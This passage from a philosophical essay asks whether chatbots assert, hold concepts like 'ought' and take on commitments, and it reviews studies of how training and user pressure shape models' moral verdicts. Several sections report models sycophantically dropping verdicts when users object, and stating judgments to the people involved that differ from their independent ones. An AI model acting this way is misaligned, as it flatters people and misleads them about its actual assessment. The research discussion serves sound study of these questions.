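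A sceptic can accept these assumptions and argue that if answering requires beliefs, and ChatGPT has none, then it did not answer. Cappelen and Dever think the observation that ChatGPT answered is better evidence than the sceptic's theory, and they reject attempts to explain it away as metaphor or loose talk. But Almotahari points out that people say just as naturally that a printer "says" its ink is low or that a security system is "deliberating". Words like these are so flexible that applying them to a machine does not show that it has the property they describe in people. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the printer can't explain its remark or answer a second question, so the observations about ChatGPT support one another in a way that those about the printer do not.

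Cappelen and Dever identify two fallacies in sceptical arguments about AI. In the "just an X" fallacy, a sceptic moves from the fact that ChatGPT predicts text to the conclusion that it is just a text predictor. One could equally argue that a hundred-dollar bill isn't valuable because it is just dyed linen and cotton. In the "performance–existence" fallacy, a sceptic treats an AI system's bizarre mistakes as proof that it has no mind. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because they can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

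Other sceptics name something that ChatGPT lacks and say that thought or language requires it, which the book calls a game of lacks. The eight candidates include the concept of truth, a body, justification, pleasure and wellbeing. A defender can answer either that ChatGPT has the thing or that thought does not require it. For example, a sceptic might say that ChatGPT can't want anything because it feels no pleasure. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that, on some theories, wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. This does not seem to require any feeling.

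Some people feel little pleasure and others cannot move, yet nobody concludes that they lack concepts. But every familiar speaker has a body, feels some things as good or bad, and can be better or worse off. A sceptic can argue that lacking all three matters, even if lacking any one of them does not.

The argument from observation also supports a weaker conclusion about "ought" than about "Paris". Even if the chatbot really answers the user's question about her sister, it may not accept the morals behind its answer, just as an anthropologist can say which acts a community calls wrong without accepting that community's morals.

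### Taking part and being used

Simonelli's opponents also appeal to inferentialism. According to Sambrotta, *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that models conform to patterns of inference without following the norms behind them. Children learn these norms because adults treat what they say as right or wrong. When adults treat a child's claim as wrong in this sense, they take her to have made a commitment, so that others can challenge her and expect her to adjust. Training a model, by contrast, adjusts probabilities. The paper concludes that the norms a model learns to respect are statistical ones about which words occur together.

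This contrast is plausible for pretraining, but users do demand reasons from a chatbot and expect it to withdraw bad advice. If these demands do not make the chatbot a participant, its responses must lack something. Their statistical origin does not show what is missing, because a model may have to learn which conclusions follow in order to predict how an argument will continue. Sambrotta is right that good performance alone cannot prove that the model follows norms, but a statistical mechanism does not rule it out.

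Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish participating in norms from being used within practices that have norms. A chess player participates in the rules of chess, whereas a pawn is only moved according to them. In their view, participation requires experience, intentionality and accountability, all of which models lack.

They support this with a formal comparison of two routes to an answer. Suppose a customer wants to know an airline's refund policy. Call her situation, including what she knows and wants to find out, h:

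- P_human(h) is the set of claims she could draw from reliable human-written sources, such as the airline's own documents.
- P_AI(h) is the set of claims that people find in the model's answer when they interpret it.
- The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), that is, if every claim in it is also one that she could draw from the sources.

If the chatbot invents a refund, its answer is unsound because it contains a claim that is not in P_human(h). The model only produces a string of words, and the customer's interpretation turns that string into a claim.

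The formalism clearly defines one kind of failure, but it cannot show that the model understands nothing, because its definitions assume from the start that the customer does the interpreting. The same diagram would fit a human clerk, whose customers also have to interpret his words, and that wouldn't show that he didn't understand his own words. The definition of soundness also fits refunds better than advice. Thoughtful people have written in favour of both honesty and tactful silence, so the chatbot could recommend either to the user who sold the ring and still count as sound.

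Floridi and colleagues also reply to the philosopher Gubelmann, who holds that RLHF brings models into norm-governed practices. They say that a model does not understand a reward as a reason, cannot consider whether to accept it and is not responsible for what it produces. They seem right about the reward. But parents give a child reasons by talking to her, and the closest parallel for a chatbot is a user objecting in words.

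In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a commitment requires the ability to take one's actions as one's own. A person who has promised to visit a friend understands that she is committed to the visit, and can later recognise whether she kept her word. Keshet says that models have no standpoint from which to do this. If the user asks about the ring twice and is advised to confess one time and to keep quiet the next, the difference may come only from the random sampling of tokens, which Keshet does not count as choosing.

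Keshet is right about the sampling, but developers can switch it off, so his objection does not apply to the process that made one piece of advice more probable than the other. He also describes training as if the model only continued text that people had written, but in RLHF, people judge the model's own replies. That doesn't give the model a standpoint, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that nothing in its training concerns its own conduct.

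### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari argues that chatbots cannot make assertions, even if they have beliefs. By an assertion he means the kind of speech in which someone gives her word to a partner in a shared inquiry. His argument, slightly simplified, is this:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her partner. She is disposed to give proper weight to what the partner is trying to find out, and to speak accordingly.
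2. When people depend on each other's cooperation in a conversation, each owes this respect to a partner who shows it.
3. Nobody owes discursive respect to a present-day chatbot.
4. So chatbots do not have it, and they are not cooperative speakers.
5. Assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So chatbots cannot assert.

The claim about reciprocity rests on fairness. Suppose a woman asks a stranger at a station whether he needs help, then says she was only curious and walks off when he starts to explain. She has broken something like an agreement. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering has wronged nobody. Almotahari infers that the chatbot was not showing the user the kind of respect that the user would have owed in return.

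Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement of a delay should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one, since passengers learn about the delay either way. Almotahari replies that passengers may learn about it from the computer as they would learn the time from a reliable clock, without anyone vouching for it.

What users owe a chatbot doesn't necessarily show what the chatbot is like. A system might reliably take account of what its user wants to know and still be owed nothing, because closing the tab does it no harm. Almotahari suggests that speakers have a claim to respect because they are vulnerable to disrespect, for instance by being made to feel small. That would explain why people owe a chatbot nothing, but not why the chatbot could not be cooperative, unless only a being that can be wronged can take others' aims seriously.

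Almotahari also uses the argument to question whether models know what sentences mean. On Dummett's view, understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true means knowing how truth should govern what people assert. Almotahari thinks that a speaker incapable of discursive respect lacks this knowledge, and asks how it could then know what the sentence means. But a swindler may be incapable of caring what his victims need to know, yet he has to understand truth very well to hide it from them. A toddler can't yet take proper account of what other people are trying to find out, but she also seems to know what "The dog is outside" means.

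On this account, a chatbot's status does not depend on how people treat it, so even a whole country of polite users would not make it a cooperative speaker. Almotahari compares the pressure some people feel to be polite to chatbots with the discomfort some players feel when a video game rewards them for hurting a virtual dog.

### Sanctions, suffering and consciousness

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, begins with the decision by *Nature* and two editors' organisations that ChatGPT cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility. Sambrotta argues that, for the same reason, ChatGPT is not a competent language user, since people hold speakers responsible by sanctioning their mistakes and machines cannot appreciate punishment or reward.

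A practice would hardly count as making claims if nobody could ever lose anything by speaking falsely, but not every speaker has to be open to sanction. A man who dictates a confession an hour before he dies is committed to it, though nobody will have time to punish him if it is false. Users also sanction chatbots often, if withdrawing trust counts as a sanction.

The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the sanction has to hurt. Sambrotta says that people use praise and blame to regulate one another's behaviour, but training regulates a model's behaviour without hurting it. If the purpose of blame is to make offenders see what they did wrong, it requires understanding, and pain is at most a way of getting their attention. A company can owe money and pay fines without feeling anything. A sceptic can fairly answer that a company's commitments depend on the people who run it, but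 those people can commit the company to something without suffering when it breaks that commitment.

Floridi and colleagues hold that commitments also require conscious agency. But Sambrotta (2023) denies that understanding a language takes any special kind of experience, and Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, also reject the assumption that understanding entails conscious experience. These views make it harder to see why a language user would have to be able to suffer. The best reason may be Haugeland's requirement that a language user care about getting things right, if such caring requires feeling. But people also show that they care through actions such as checking an answer that nobody has questioned, and it is disputed whether a machine that did all of this would still lack something.

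Persistence is a more plausible requirement for commitment than the ability to suffer. A promise is about what someone will do later, so a chatbot that remembers nothing from a conversation can neither keep a promise nor withdraw it the next day. Engineers can remove this obstacle by giving a system lasting memory, but nobody knows how to give it the ability to suffer.

### Proxies, learners and make-believe

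Several accounts explain why chatbots seem to assert things without treating them as full speakers. Sambrotta describes three of them.

On the proxy account, the chatbot speaks for someone else, as a press officer speaks for a minister. The account works well when it is clear who that is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer false information about the refund policy for bereaved travellers, and the airline had to pay. The account works less well for the advice about the ring, since no one at the company that provides the chatbot has a view about what the user should tell her sister. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* rejects the account for this reason. The account also covers only who is answerable, not whether the chatbot understands what it says. A minister is bound by a press officer's statement even if the press officer doesn't understand it.

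Williams and Bayne place chatbots between speakers and non-speakers, describing their claims as "proto-assertions", like those of a child just starting to learn a language. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* objects that a young child partially grasps the norms of inference, while a model responds to norms of a different kind. This objection depends on the paper's claim that models respond only to statistics. If a chatbot sometimes changes its advice because it has been given a better reason, and sometimes because the user sounds annoyed, it seems fair to say that it partially grasps the norms of inference too.

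Mallory compares talking to a chatbot to a game of make-believe. Pretence can convey real information. Someone who says a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot tells her listener where it is, though neither believes Italy is a boot. In the same way, users can learn from a chatbot by treating its outputs as if a person had asserted them. On this view, human treatment creates the chatbot's commitments, but only within the game. Cappelen and Dever object that players can stop pretending or change the game, whereas people who read a chatbot's answer can't easily do either. A defender could reply that filmgoers can't easily stop fearing a monster they know isn't real.

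Sambrotta prefers to call chatbot outputs "degenerate speech acts". If a guest with no authority to marry people reads out the wedding service, the words are the usual ones but nobody gets married. Similarly, a chatbot's claim has the form of an assertion, but there is no one to take on the commitment. This describes the sceptic's position well but gives no new reason to accept it.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks much of this disagreement comes from treating the requirements of one theory of meaning as conditions on language in general. If speaking requires the intentions that the philosopher Paul Grice described, in which a speaker intends her audience to recognise what she intends, then chatbots do not speak. But much human speech would not count either, including "How's it going?" and the words of a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want". Leighton recommends starting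 from what the rival theories have in common, such as the role of language in coordinating action, supporting inferences and responding to correction, and adding further requirements only when they help with a particular question.

On this approach, chatbots already participate in language because they respond to norms, but they do not own those norms because they do not treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable. A linguist studying how conversations work may only need to know whether a chatbot responds to norms, while a court deciding whom to blame needs to know whether it owns them.

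This usefully stops people arguing about the word "speak", but it is less neutral than it sounds. Sambrotta would deny that chatbots respond to norms at all, and Cappelen and Dever would reject Leighton's assumption that they have no mental states. Leighton also says that practices of uptake, correction and coordination help give symbols their content. That makes the meaning of the chatbot's "ought" depend constitutively on what people do with such outputs, which is one of the theories in dispute.

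### The comparison with children

Adults treat children as speakers before the children can speak competently. When a baby says "ba", her father answers, "Yes, that's your ball," although she may have meant nothing by it. Because he and others keep answering as if she had said something, she eventually learns to say things and mean them. Her concepts depend causally on this treatment, and on Brandom's theory they also depend on it constitutively. Nobody concludes that her concept of a ball is unreal. So a chatbot's concepts can't be unreal simply because they depend on how people treat it.

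Cappelen and Dever point out that children burst into tears over something an imaginary friend said, or wander off mid-conversation, and no one takes this as evidence that they have no minds. Odd behaviour therefore proves little about whether something has a mind. But we have other evidence that children have minds, such as their similarity to adults, and we lack this evidence for chatbots.

One suggested difference between a child and a machine is that the child will grow up. Sellars's learner becomes a critic of other people's speech, and Almotahari says that adults who talk to very young children act as caretakers and don't expect equal treatment in return. However, a child's future can't make her present concepts real. If a girl dies at three, her death doesn't change which concepts she had, even though she never became her parents' equal. Some disabled adults will never be able to take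 full part in an argument but may still know what a promise is.

Another difference between a child and a system that only produces text is that the child has needs before she has words. A two-year-old wants a biscuit, and saying "want" helps her get it. She therefore has a reason to care whether people understand her, and the word has a practical use from the start. The difference would be smaller if a machine had goals of its own and used words to pursue them.

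Whether a machine has a concept of its own seems to depend mostly on whether the machine or a human applies it. Early in the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to solve sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he noticed small changes in his questioner's posture, and that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had no concept of addition, because the questioner was doing the adding. A child who learned addition from her teacher does have the concept, because she can add without the teacher present.

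A chatbot would not have a real concept of obligation if it only gave whatever verdict the user seemed to want, or if its sentences about obligation had no systematic connection until readers supplied one. Its concept would then be as unreal as the arithmetic of Clever Hans, the horse. But if the chatbot applied the concept to cases nobody had judged for it, kept its verdict when the user was only annoyed, and changed it when she gave a good reason, its training would no more count against its having the concept than schooling counts against a child's having one.

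Children also show that someone can have a concept before she can be held to full commitments. A three-year-old knows what "mine" means, and may correct her brother when he misuses it, long before anyone could hold her to a contract. This is awkward for the view that having a concept requires being fully answerable for its use. Brandom can say that her parents hold her answerable in small ways, by asking "Is it really yours?" and expecting her to give the toy back. But if that is enough for her to have the concept, sceptics need to explain why a chatbot doesn't qualify when users hold it to its claims in small ways too.

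### Artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what it would take for a machine to be a person. Their answer, which doesn't mention feeling, relies on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that people count as full and equal members of society because they have two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, which includes having ends of one's own. The sense of justice enables someone to justify her actions to others. Others may have to justify their actions to her because she has ends of her own, which they can help or hinder.

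A sense of justice involves understanding principles, applying them to cases and acting from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that Rawls's idea of understanding is fairly modest, since he expects every citizen to acquire it at school. Applying the principles means judging, for example, whether a proposed law would take away some group's basic liberties. They see no reason why understanding or applying the principles should require experience.

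Acting from a principle requires more than acting in accordance with it. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because an inspector is watching acts in accordance with honesty. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls was concerned about such people because they would stop complying as soon as it suited them. On this reading, a machine acts from principles of justice if its commitment to them is robust enough to hold even when breaking them would serve its interests. They add that, as Kant observed, nobody can be certain of acting from duty, so it would be unfair to demand more proof from a machine than people can give.

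Robustness seems necessary but may not be enough. They mention mechanisms that could make a machine's commitment robust, including software that monitors its behaviour and blocks any action that would break the rules. A man whose brother grabs his arm every time he reaches for the till is reliably prevented from stealing, but he isn't honest. To act from a principle, the machine would have to choose its actions because of what the principle requires, just as Rudder's conclusion determined which payment it made.

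Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that current systems have either moral power, or that the powers will appear by themselves as models improve. Developers would probably have to design systems to have them. People exercise these powers over a whole life, so the powers have to last, and it is doubtful that a model running for a few minutes could have them.

If developers built such a system, its capacities would depend causally on how they had trained it. But for Rawls, persons are "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", so their claims on others count even if no one grants them that standing. A machine with both moral powers would therefore be a person even if everyone treated it as a tool. On Brandom's theory, its commitments would also require a community that recognised it, so people who refused to answer its reasons could deprive it of a standing it would already have on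 Rawls's view.

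## How dependence on human treatment can be tested

Watching machines is not enough to tell whether Brandom or Rawls is right about a machine's standing, but experiments can answer some narrower questions. A common way to test for dependence is to change one thing, hold everything else constant and observe the result. The table applies this method to a chatbot's use of "ought".

| Test | What causal dependence predicts | What constitutive dependence predicts |
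|---|---|---|
| Keep the model fixed and change how people treat its outputs. | An objection can change the next reply, though the weights stay the same. | If present treatment matters, "ought" can change its meaning while the outputs stay the same. If only past treatment matters, it can't. |
| Keep the treatment fixed and change the model. | Two models can still use "ought" differently, because treatment is only one cause among several. | If treatment alone gives "ought" its meaning, the word means the same in both models. If internal states also contribute, it may not. |
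| Remove the people. | A model that nobody has rated uses "ought" differently from one that people have rated. | "Ought" never gets its meaning, or loses it when people stop responding. |
| Ask whether the model could be right where everyone who assesses it is wrong. | Nothing, since the cause of a verdict does not settle whether it is true. | If people's verdicts settle what is correct, the model can't be right. If they only make it answerable for what it says, it can. |

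Experiments can test causal dependence directly. Researchers can object to one answer and accept another, or train two copies of a model on different ratings, and compare what the models write. Constitutive dependence is harder to test because it concerns what outputs mean, and identical outputs can differ in meaning. A physiologist's instruments can show what makes a woman's arm go up at an auction, but they can't show that she has bid for a clock, since the same movement in the street would be a wave. To know that it is a bid, the physiologist has to know how auctions work. Similarly, researchers who want to show that a chatbot's "ought" has changed in meaning need a theory of meaning as well as a record of what the chatbot wrote.

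Experiments can still undermine an argument for a constitutive claim. Someone might argue that a chatbot's moral claims have only the force that users give them, because the chatbot drops any claim that a user disputes. Researchers can test whether the chatbot drops every disputed claim.

### Two societies with the same chatbot

Imagine two English-speaking societies that run identical copies of one chatbot. In the advice society, a user who reads "You ought to tell your sister the truth" may act on it, ask why, or complain later that it was bad advice. In the layout society, the display software bolds any line containing "ought", and readers take the word in a reply as a formatting mark for the main line. They use "ought" among themselves as we do, but it wouldn't occur to them to ask the chatbot for a reason.

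Suppose each copy receives the same question and gives the same reply. No measurement of the weights or the text could tell the copies apart, but theories of meaning disagree about whether the two replies mean the same:

- If meaning comes from the training text, as Mandelkern and Linzen hold, "ought" means the same in both societies, and the layout society misreads it.
- If it comes from the model's dispositions or from the history that selected its internal states, "ought" also means the same in both, since the copies share their dispositions and their history.
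- If actual readers supply the meaning, "ought" is advice in one society and a formatting mark in the other.
- On Brandom's theory, nobody in the layout society holds the chatbot to anything, so it has no commitments there. Whether the word also differs in meaning depends on whether its norms come from how people treat the chatbot or from how English speakers treat one another.

The layout society seems to misread the word. If a man gets a Chinese character tattooed on his arm because he likes its shape, the tattoo is still a word, even if everyone he knows takes it for decoration. But a long practice can change what a word means. "Goodbye" began as "God be with you", and few people who say it now mean it as a prayer. If the layout society kept up its practice for centuries, it would be less clear that its readers were making a mistake. The case therefore counts against the view that present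 treatment fixes the meaning of each output, but not against the view that treatment changes meanings slowly.

The two copies would probably not stay identical. If the layout society's developers retrained their chatbot, raters there would reward it for putting "ought" in the most important line, whatever that line was about. It might then start a recipe with "The oven ought 200 degrees." The copies' outputs would then differ, and a dispositional theory would imply that the retraining had changed the word's meaning.

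### When users object

Real users mostly treat "ought" as advice, and researchers can vary how users respond to it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 240 short first-person accounts, including one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", into the conversation as if the model had already given it. A scripted user then stated the opposite opinion, asked something like "Are you sure?", or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their main measure subtracts the effect of the neutral remark:

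yielding = P(model drops the verdict after an opposing opinion) − P(model drops it after a neutral remark)

For the base version of OLMo-3 7B, an openly published model, the difference was 0.54. The neutral remark is needed for comparison because models also drop verdicts that nobody has disputed. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the probability that the chatbot Hermes-3 would drop the verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own chatbot, built from the same base model, the probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. This smaller rise is weak evidence that Meta's chatbot is firmer, because it dropped the verdict about half the time without any pressure.

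Huang and Cai supplied both verdicts in turn, so some changes corrected a bad verdict. The models also had not chosen the verdicts they dropped. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, avoided this second problem by first asking eight models for their own answers to 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a reminder of the model's answer and an argument for a different one.

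When the argument favoured a position one or two points from the models' own, their average answer moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it, compared with 7 to 24 per cent when the position was four or more points away. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models. In a smaller check on four models with 17 factual questions, distance generally made no clear difference.

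Wang and Koch also took a position that a model had not chosen and told the model it was its own earlier answer, the user's, or another AI system's. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then preferred that position to its original answer in 91 per cent of cases when told it was its own, 44 per cent when told it was the user's, and 17 per cent when told it was another AI system's. Newer models switched less often. GPT-5.4 adopted the position in only 12 per cent of cases when told it was its own earlier answer.

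These models do not simply agree with whoever spoke last. But Wang and Koch point out that closeness and ownership are not evidence for a view. A model that resists a distant view may be ignoring a good argument for it. *SWAY* (2026) found that six models yielded to assumptions built into users' questions, but it likewise notes that changing position in response to a user is not always a fault. It also reports that telling a model not to be sycophantic, meaning not to go along with users just to please them, can make it more sycophantic.

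These experiments are good evidence that a model's verdicts depend causally on how people are currently treating its outputs, because an objection changes what the model says next. But they are poor evidence that "wrong" gets its meaning from the objection. An employee who agrees with her boss that a colleague behaved badly, and would have agreed if her boss had said the opposite, still knows what "badly" means. The experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that the model has made its own judgment, especially when it drops a verdict after someone disagrees without giving a reason.

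### Whether verdicts survive a change of wording or audience

A model could also change its verdict when nobody objects. Wang and Koch reworded a fifth of their dilemmas in two more ways. The most probable answer was the same for all three wordings in 50 to 75 per cent of these dilemmas, depending on the model. The models' rankings of the dilemmas changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.87 between wordings. So the wording often moved an answer by a point or so without changing which cases a model leaned towards permitting.

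A model can be stable in this way and still yield to users. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes a verdict that stays the same when the order of the options is reversed from one that withstands the user's own premises. According to its subtitle, training models on moral arguments that the models themselves had rewarded made them "decisive but pliable".

The judgments a model expresses can also depend on its audience. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first judged the posts independently and then replied to the people who wrote them. All seven expressed significantly different judgments in the two settings. Models that had judged an action wrong often left that judgment out of their replies.

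People do this too. A man may tell his wife that her brother behaved terribly and tell the brother that it was a difficult situation. We would normally take what he told his wife as his real opinion, because he had no reason to be tactful with her. It is less obvious which of a chatbot's verdicts to treat as its real opinion, since its developers may have trained it for both settings.

These experiments compare one thing a model writes with another, so they don't show whether it acts on its conclusions. Rudder's conclusions controlled its payments, but Banner's did not. To find out which one a real model resembles, researchers could give it a dummy bank account, ask which debt it ought to pay first, edit its written conclusion before it pays, and check whether the payment changes.

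### Two probes of one answer

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad used Brandom's account of commitment to examine a single conversation much more closely. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Its answer favoured regulation over a ban. Muhammad read it as making four claims: adults should be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can give lonely people genuine comfort, they also carry risks such as dependency, and a ban would therefore be disproportionate.

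Muhammad then tested these commitments in two ways. First, he asked Claude to reconsider in more moral terms, using the phrases "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns and called for stronger regulation, but it still opposed a ban, pointing out that governments regulate social media rather than banning it. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice is much weaker if companies exploit lonely people, and that Claude did not explain why regulation would still be enough.

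In the second probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude said this would conflict with its claim about comfort, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it mostly treated the finding as hypothetical and never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing how someone should revise a view than at revising its own.

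This conclusion is stricter than the evidence requires. Muhammad invented the studies, and a person who doubted that they existed could sensibly answer "If that's true, I'd have to think again." Many people also believe that an industry such as gambling exploits its customers and that governments should regulate it rather than ban it. Muhammad accepts that his test is narrow and his standard strict, and that most everyday conversation might fail. One conversation with one model cannot show how often Claude would withdraw the claim, or whether people given the same two prompts would do better.

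Muhammad's method examines whether a change in one claim leads to the right changes in others, which the larger studies don't test. Huang and Cai count how often a model drops a verdict after an objection, while Muhammad criticises Claude for not dropping a claim. To tell responsiveness to reasons from mere compliance or stubbornness, researchers would have to vary the reason while keeping the pressure the same. They could have hundreds of users object in equally confident words, half citing a relevant finding and half an irrelevant one, and then check whether the model changed the claims that depended on the disputed one.

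### The same treatment for different models

Researchers can test how much the model itself contributes by changing it while holding human treatment fixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports such a test on reward models, the networks that turn raters' choices into scores. The experiments trained them on different base models while controlling the source and amount of the data. The reward models still favoured different values, and the differences between those built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma matched differences already in the base models. So the raters' choices alone did not determine which replies would score well.

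Some moral distinctions appear in models before humans rate any of their outputs. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate representations of five kinds of moral concern, including loyalty, authority and sanctity, in base models from all seven families it examined. It concluded that later training rearranges this structure but does not create it.

Other studies follow the opinions a model expresses from one stage of training to the next. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion weights. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", covering 11 topics. GPT-4o classified five replies to each question as supportive, neutral or opposed, and two of the researchers agreed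 with 92 per cent of a sample of 100 classifications. The researchers measured change as the difference in the average probability of each stance between the start and end of a training stage.

Training on example replies had a large and early effect. On immigration, examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Examples from Alpaca, a synthetic collection, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. The examples had similar leanings, with 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

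Training on comparisons between replies usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect with two popular datasets as minimal to none, although one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 0.27, which is not obviously small. They attribute the weak effect to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected replies differed mostly in style rather than opinion.

To test this explanation, they created 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides and marked the supportive reply as the preferred one. On immigration, direct preference optimisation raised the smallest Llama model's support by 0.53. A simplified variant raised it by 0.15, and the standard reinforcement learning method with a penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities did not raise it. The same preferences can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the training algorithm.

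These results complicate the claim that ratings give a model its values. A model that learns from example replies is not learning from how people treat its own outputs. The preferences in UltraFeedback, one of the two popular datasets, came from an AI system rather than human raters. The study shows that preferences can strongly affect what a model says, but that the examples may matter more in common practice.

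Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of opinions more systematically. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then built 11 sets of training data, with one group's answers making up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. They trained three base models on these sets in five ways, and scored the results by a simple ratio:

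agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If the models copied the mixture of answers in their training data, data with 70 per cent Democratic answers would produce a score of 0.7. On questions the training data covered, all five methods generally pushed the score further from 0.5 than the mixture was, so a majority in the data became a larger majority in the models' answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture.

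Earlier training also affected how easily a model's answers could be changed. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that favoured Democratic answers and instructed them to ignore their earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39 per cent of the questions, compared with 14 per cent for those that had favoured Democratic answers from the start. Two models can therefore give similar answers but respond differently to pressure because their training differed.

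Opinions even passed between models through apparently neutral material. Liu and colleagues had opinionated models answer 5,000 questions on common sense, school subjects or mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models moved towards the political, educational or religious leanings of the models that wrote the answers. During this training, nobody rated the smaller models' opinions or showed them examples of the opinions they acquired.

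Huang and Cai studied the same question by comparing 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. In most histories, models already yielded to users before posttraining, which then raised or lowered how much they yielded on average. But posttraining strongly affected which accounts a model would yield on. For six chatbots built from shared base models, predicting this pattern from the version saved after preference training removed 85 to 98 per cent of the remaining error. Predicting it from a related chatbot with the same base removed at most 44 per cent, and predicting it from the base model removed at most 15 per cent.

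This doesn't contradict *Value Drifts*, because a model's average opinion on immigration can stay the same while the cases in which it gives way change. Measuring only the average can therefore miss much of what posttraining does.

None of these studies measures a change in what "ought" means. A woman who used to support immigration and now opposes it has changed her mind about what the government ought to do, but she still means the same thing by "ought". To look for a change in meaning, researchers could track inferences instead of opinions. They might check whether each version of a model treats "You ought to tell her" as incompatible with "You have no reason to tell her", regardless of what it recommends. If that pattern existed before anyone rated the outputs and stayed the same afterwards, an inferentialist would have little reason to think that the ratings had given the word its meaning.

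### Models without people

Removing people could mean taking them out of a conversation, out of training or out of the world. Researchers have mostly done the first. Ashery and colleagues did this in the 2025 experiments on conventions that Fenoglio discusses. Model agents met in pairs, and each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. The groups settled on a shared name although no agent could see what the whole group was doing.

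This shows that models can develop a convention that no person chose. But the models had learned what a name is, and why anyone would want to agree on one, from text that people wrote. Developers had also tuned the models, and the experimenters decided what earned points. Removing people from the conversation therefore left most of the earlier human influence in place.

Wang and Koch also had models deliberate without people. One agent answered a dilemma, three copies of the same model argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and the first agent answered again. When all three copies disagreed with the first agent, the two less capable models in the study abandoned their initial position in 91.5 per cent of trials, while the more capable models did so in 41.5 per cent. Some of the more capable models held their view most firmly when one copy supported them and two opposed them. The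 results resemble those of classic experiments on human conformity, which is unsurprising if the models learned from human writing how people behave in groups.

A norm requires people to treat departures from it as mistakes, not just to agree. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built an artificial community that punished such departures. Two agents debated difficult exam questions while following an arbitrary rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with "brimble". A newcomer that broke the rule got only the reply "No response." If it followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. Wynn and colleagues call the ability to work out such rules "normative competence". They used 48 invented or arbitrary rules so that models could not rely on norms remembered from training.

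Newcomers that had only a record of past debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when an advanced model wrote their messages. They did better when given a component that looked for a rule and edited their messages to fit it. But they also copied habits that nobody enforced. If the community required a smiling face and one member happened to write in lower case, a newcomer might adopt both.

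Wynn and colleagues then put newcomers at a disadvantage if they copied. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Earlier research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the newcomers kept copying, ran short of words, and did worse at both the rule and the questions. With the strongest model, both results fell by more than half.

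This is evidence that current systems can imitate a community without working out which of its habits are norms. It does not show that they misunderstand "ought", a word they encounter in millions of sentences that include reasons and objections. The silent treatment also gave the newcomer very little information, and no people attempted the same task. The experiment also does not show models creating their own norms, because the experimenters told the other agents to enforce the rule.

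Researchers could remove human influence more thoroughly by starting with networks that had never processed human text and letting them develop signals while solving problems together. But they would then face the same difficulty as Brandom's anthropologist. Suppose one network flashes a signal whenever another takes more than its share of electricity, and the other then returns some. The signal might mean "You ought not to have taken that", or it might just trigger the return. People would have to interpret the exchange to decide which. Removing more human influence therefore makes it harder to tell whether the networks have a word for "ought".

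### When the outputs change human norms

A model's outputs also influence the people who judge them. *Technohybridism* calls this recursive semantic normalisation. A model generates a phrase, people or institutions take it up, some keep using it, and it becomes part of the language that others learn from. This can happen without further training of the model.

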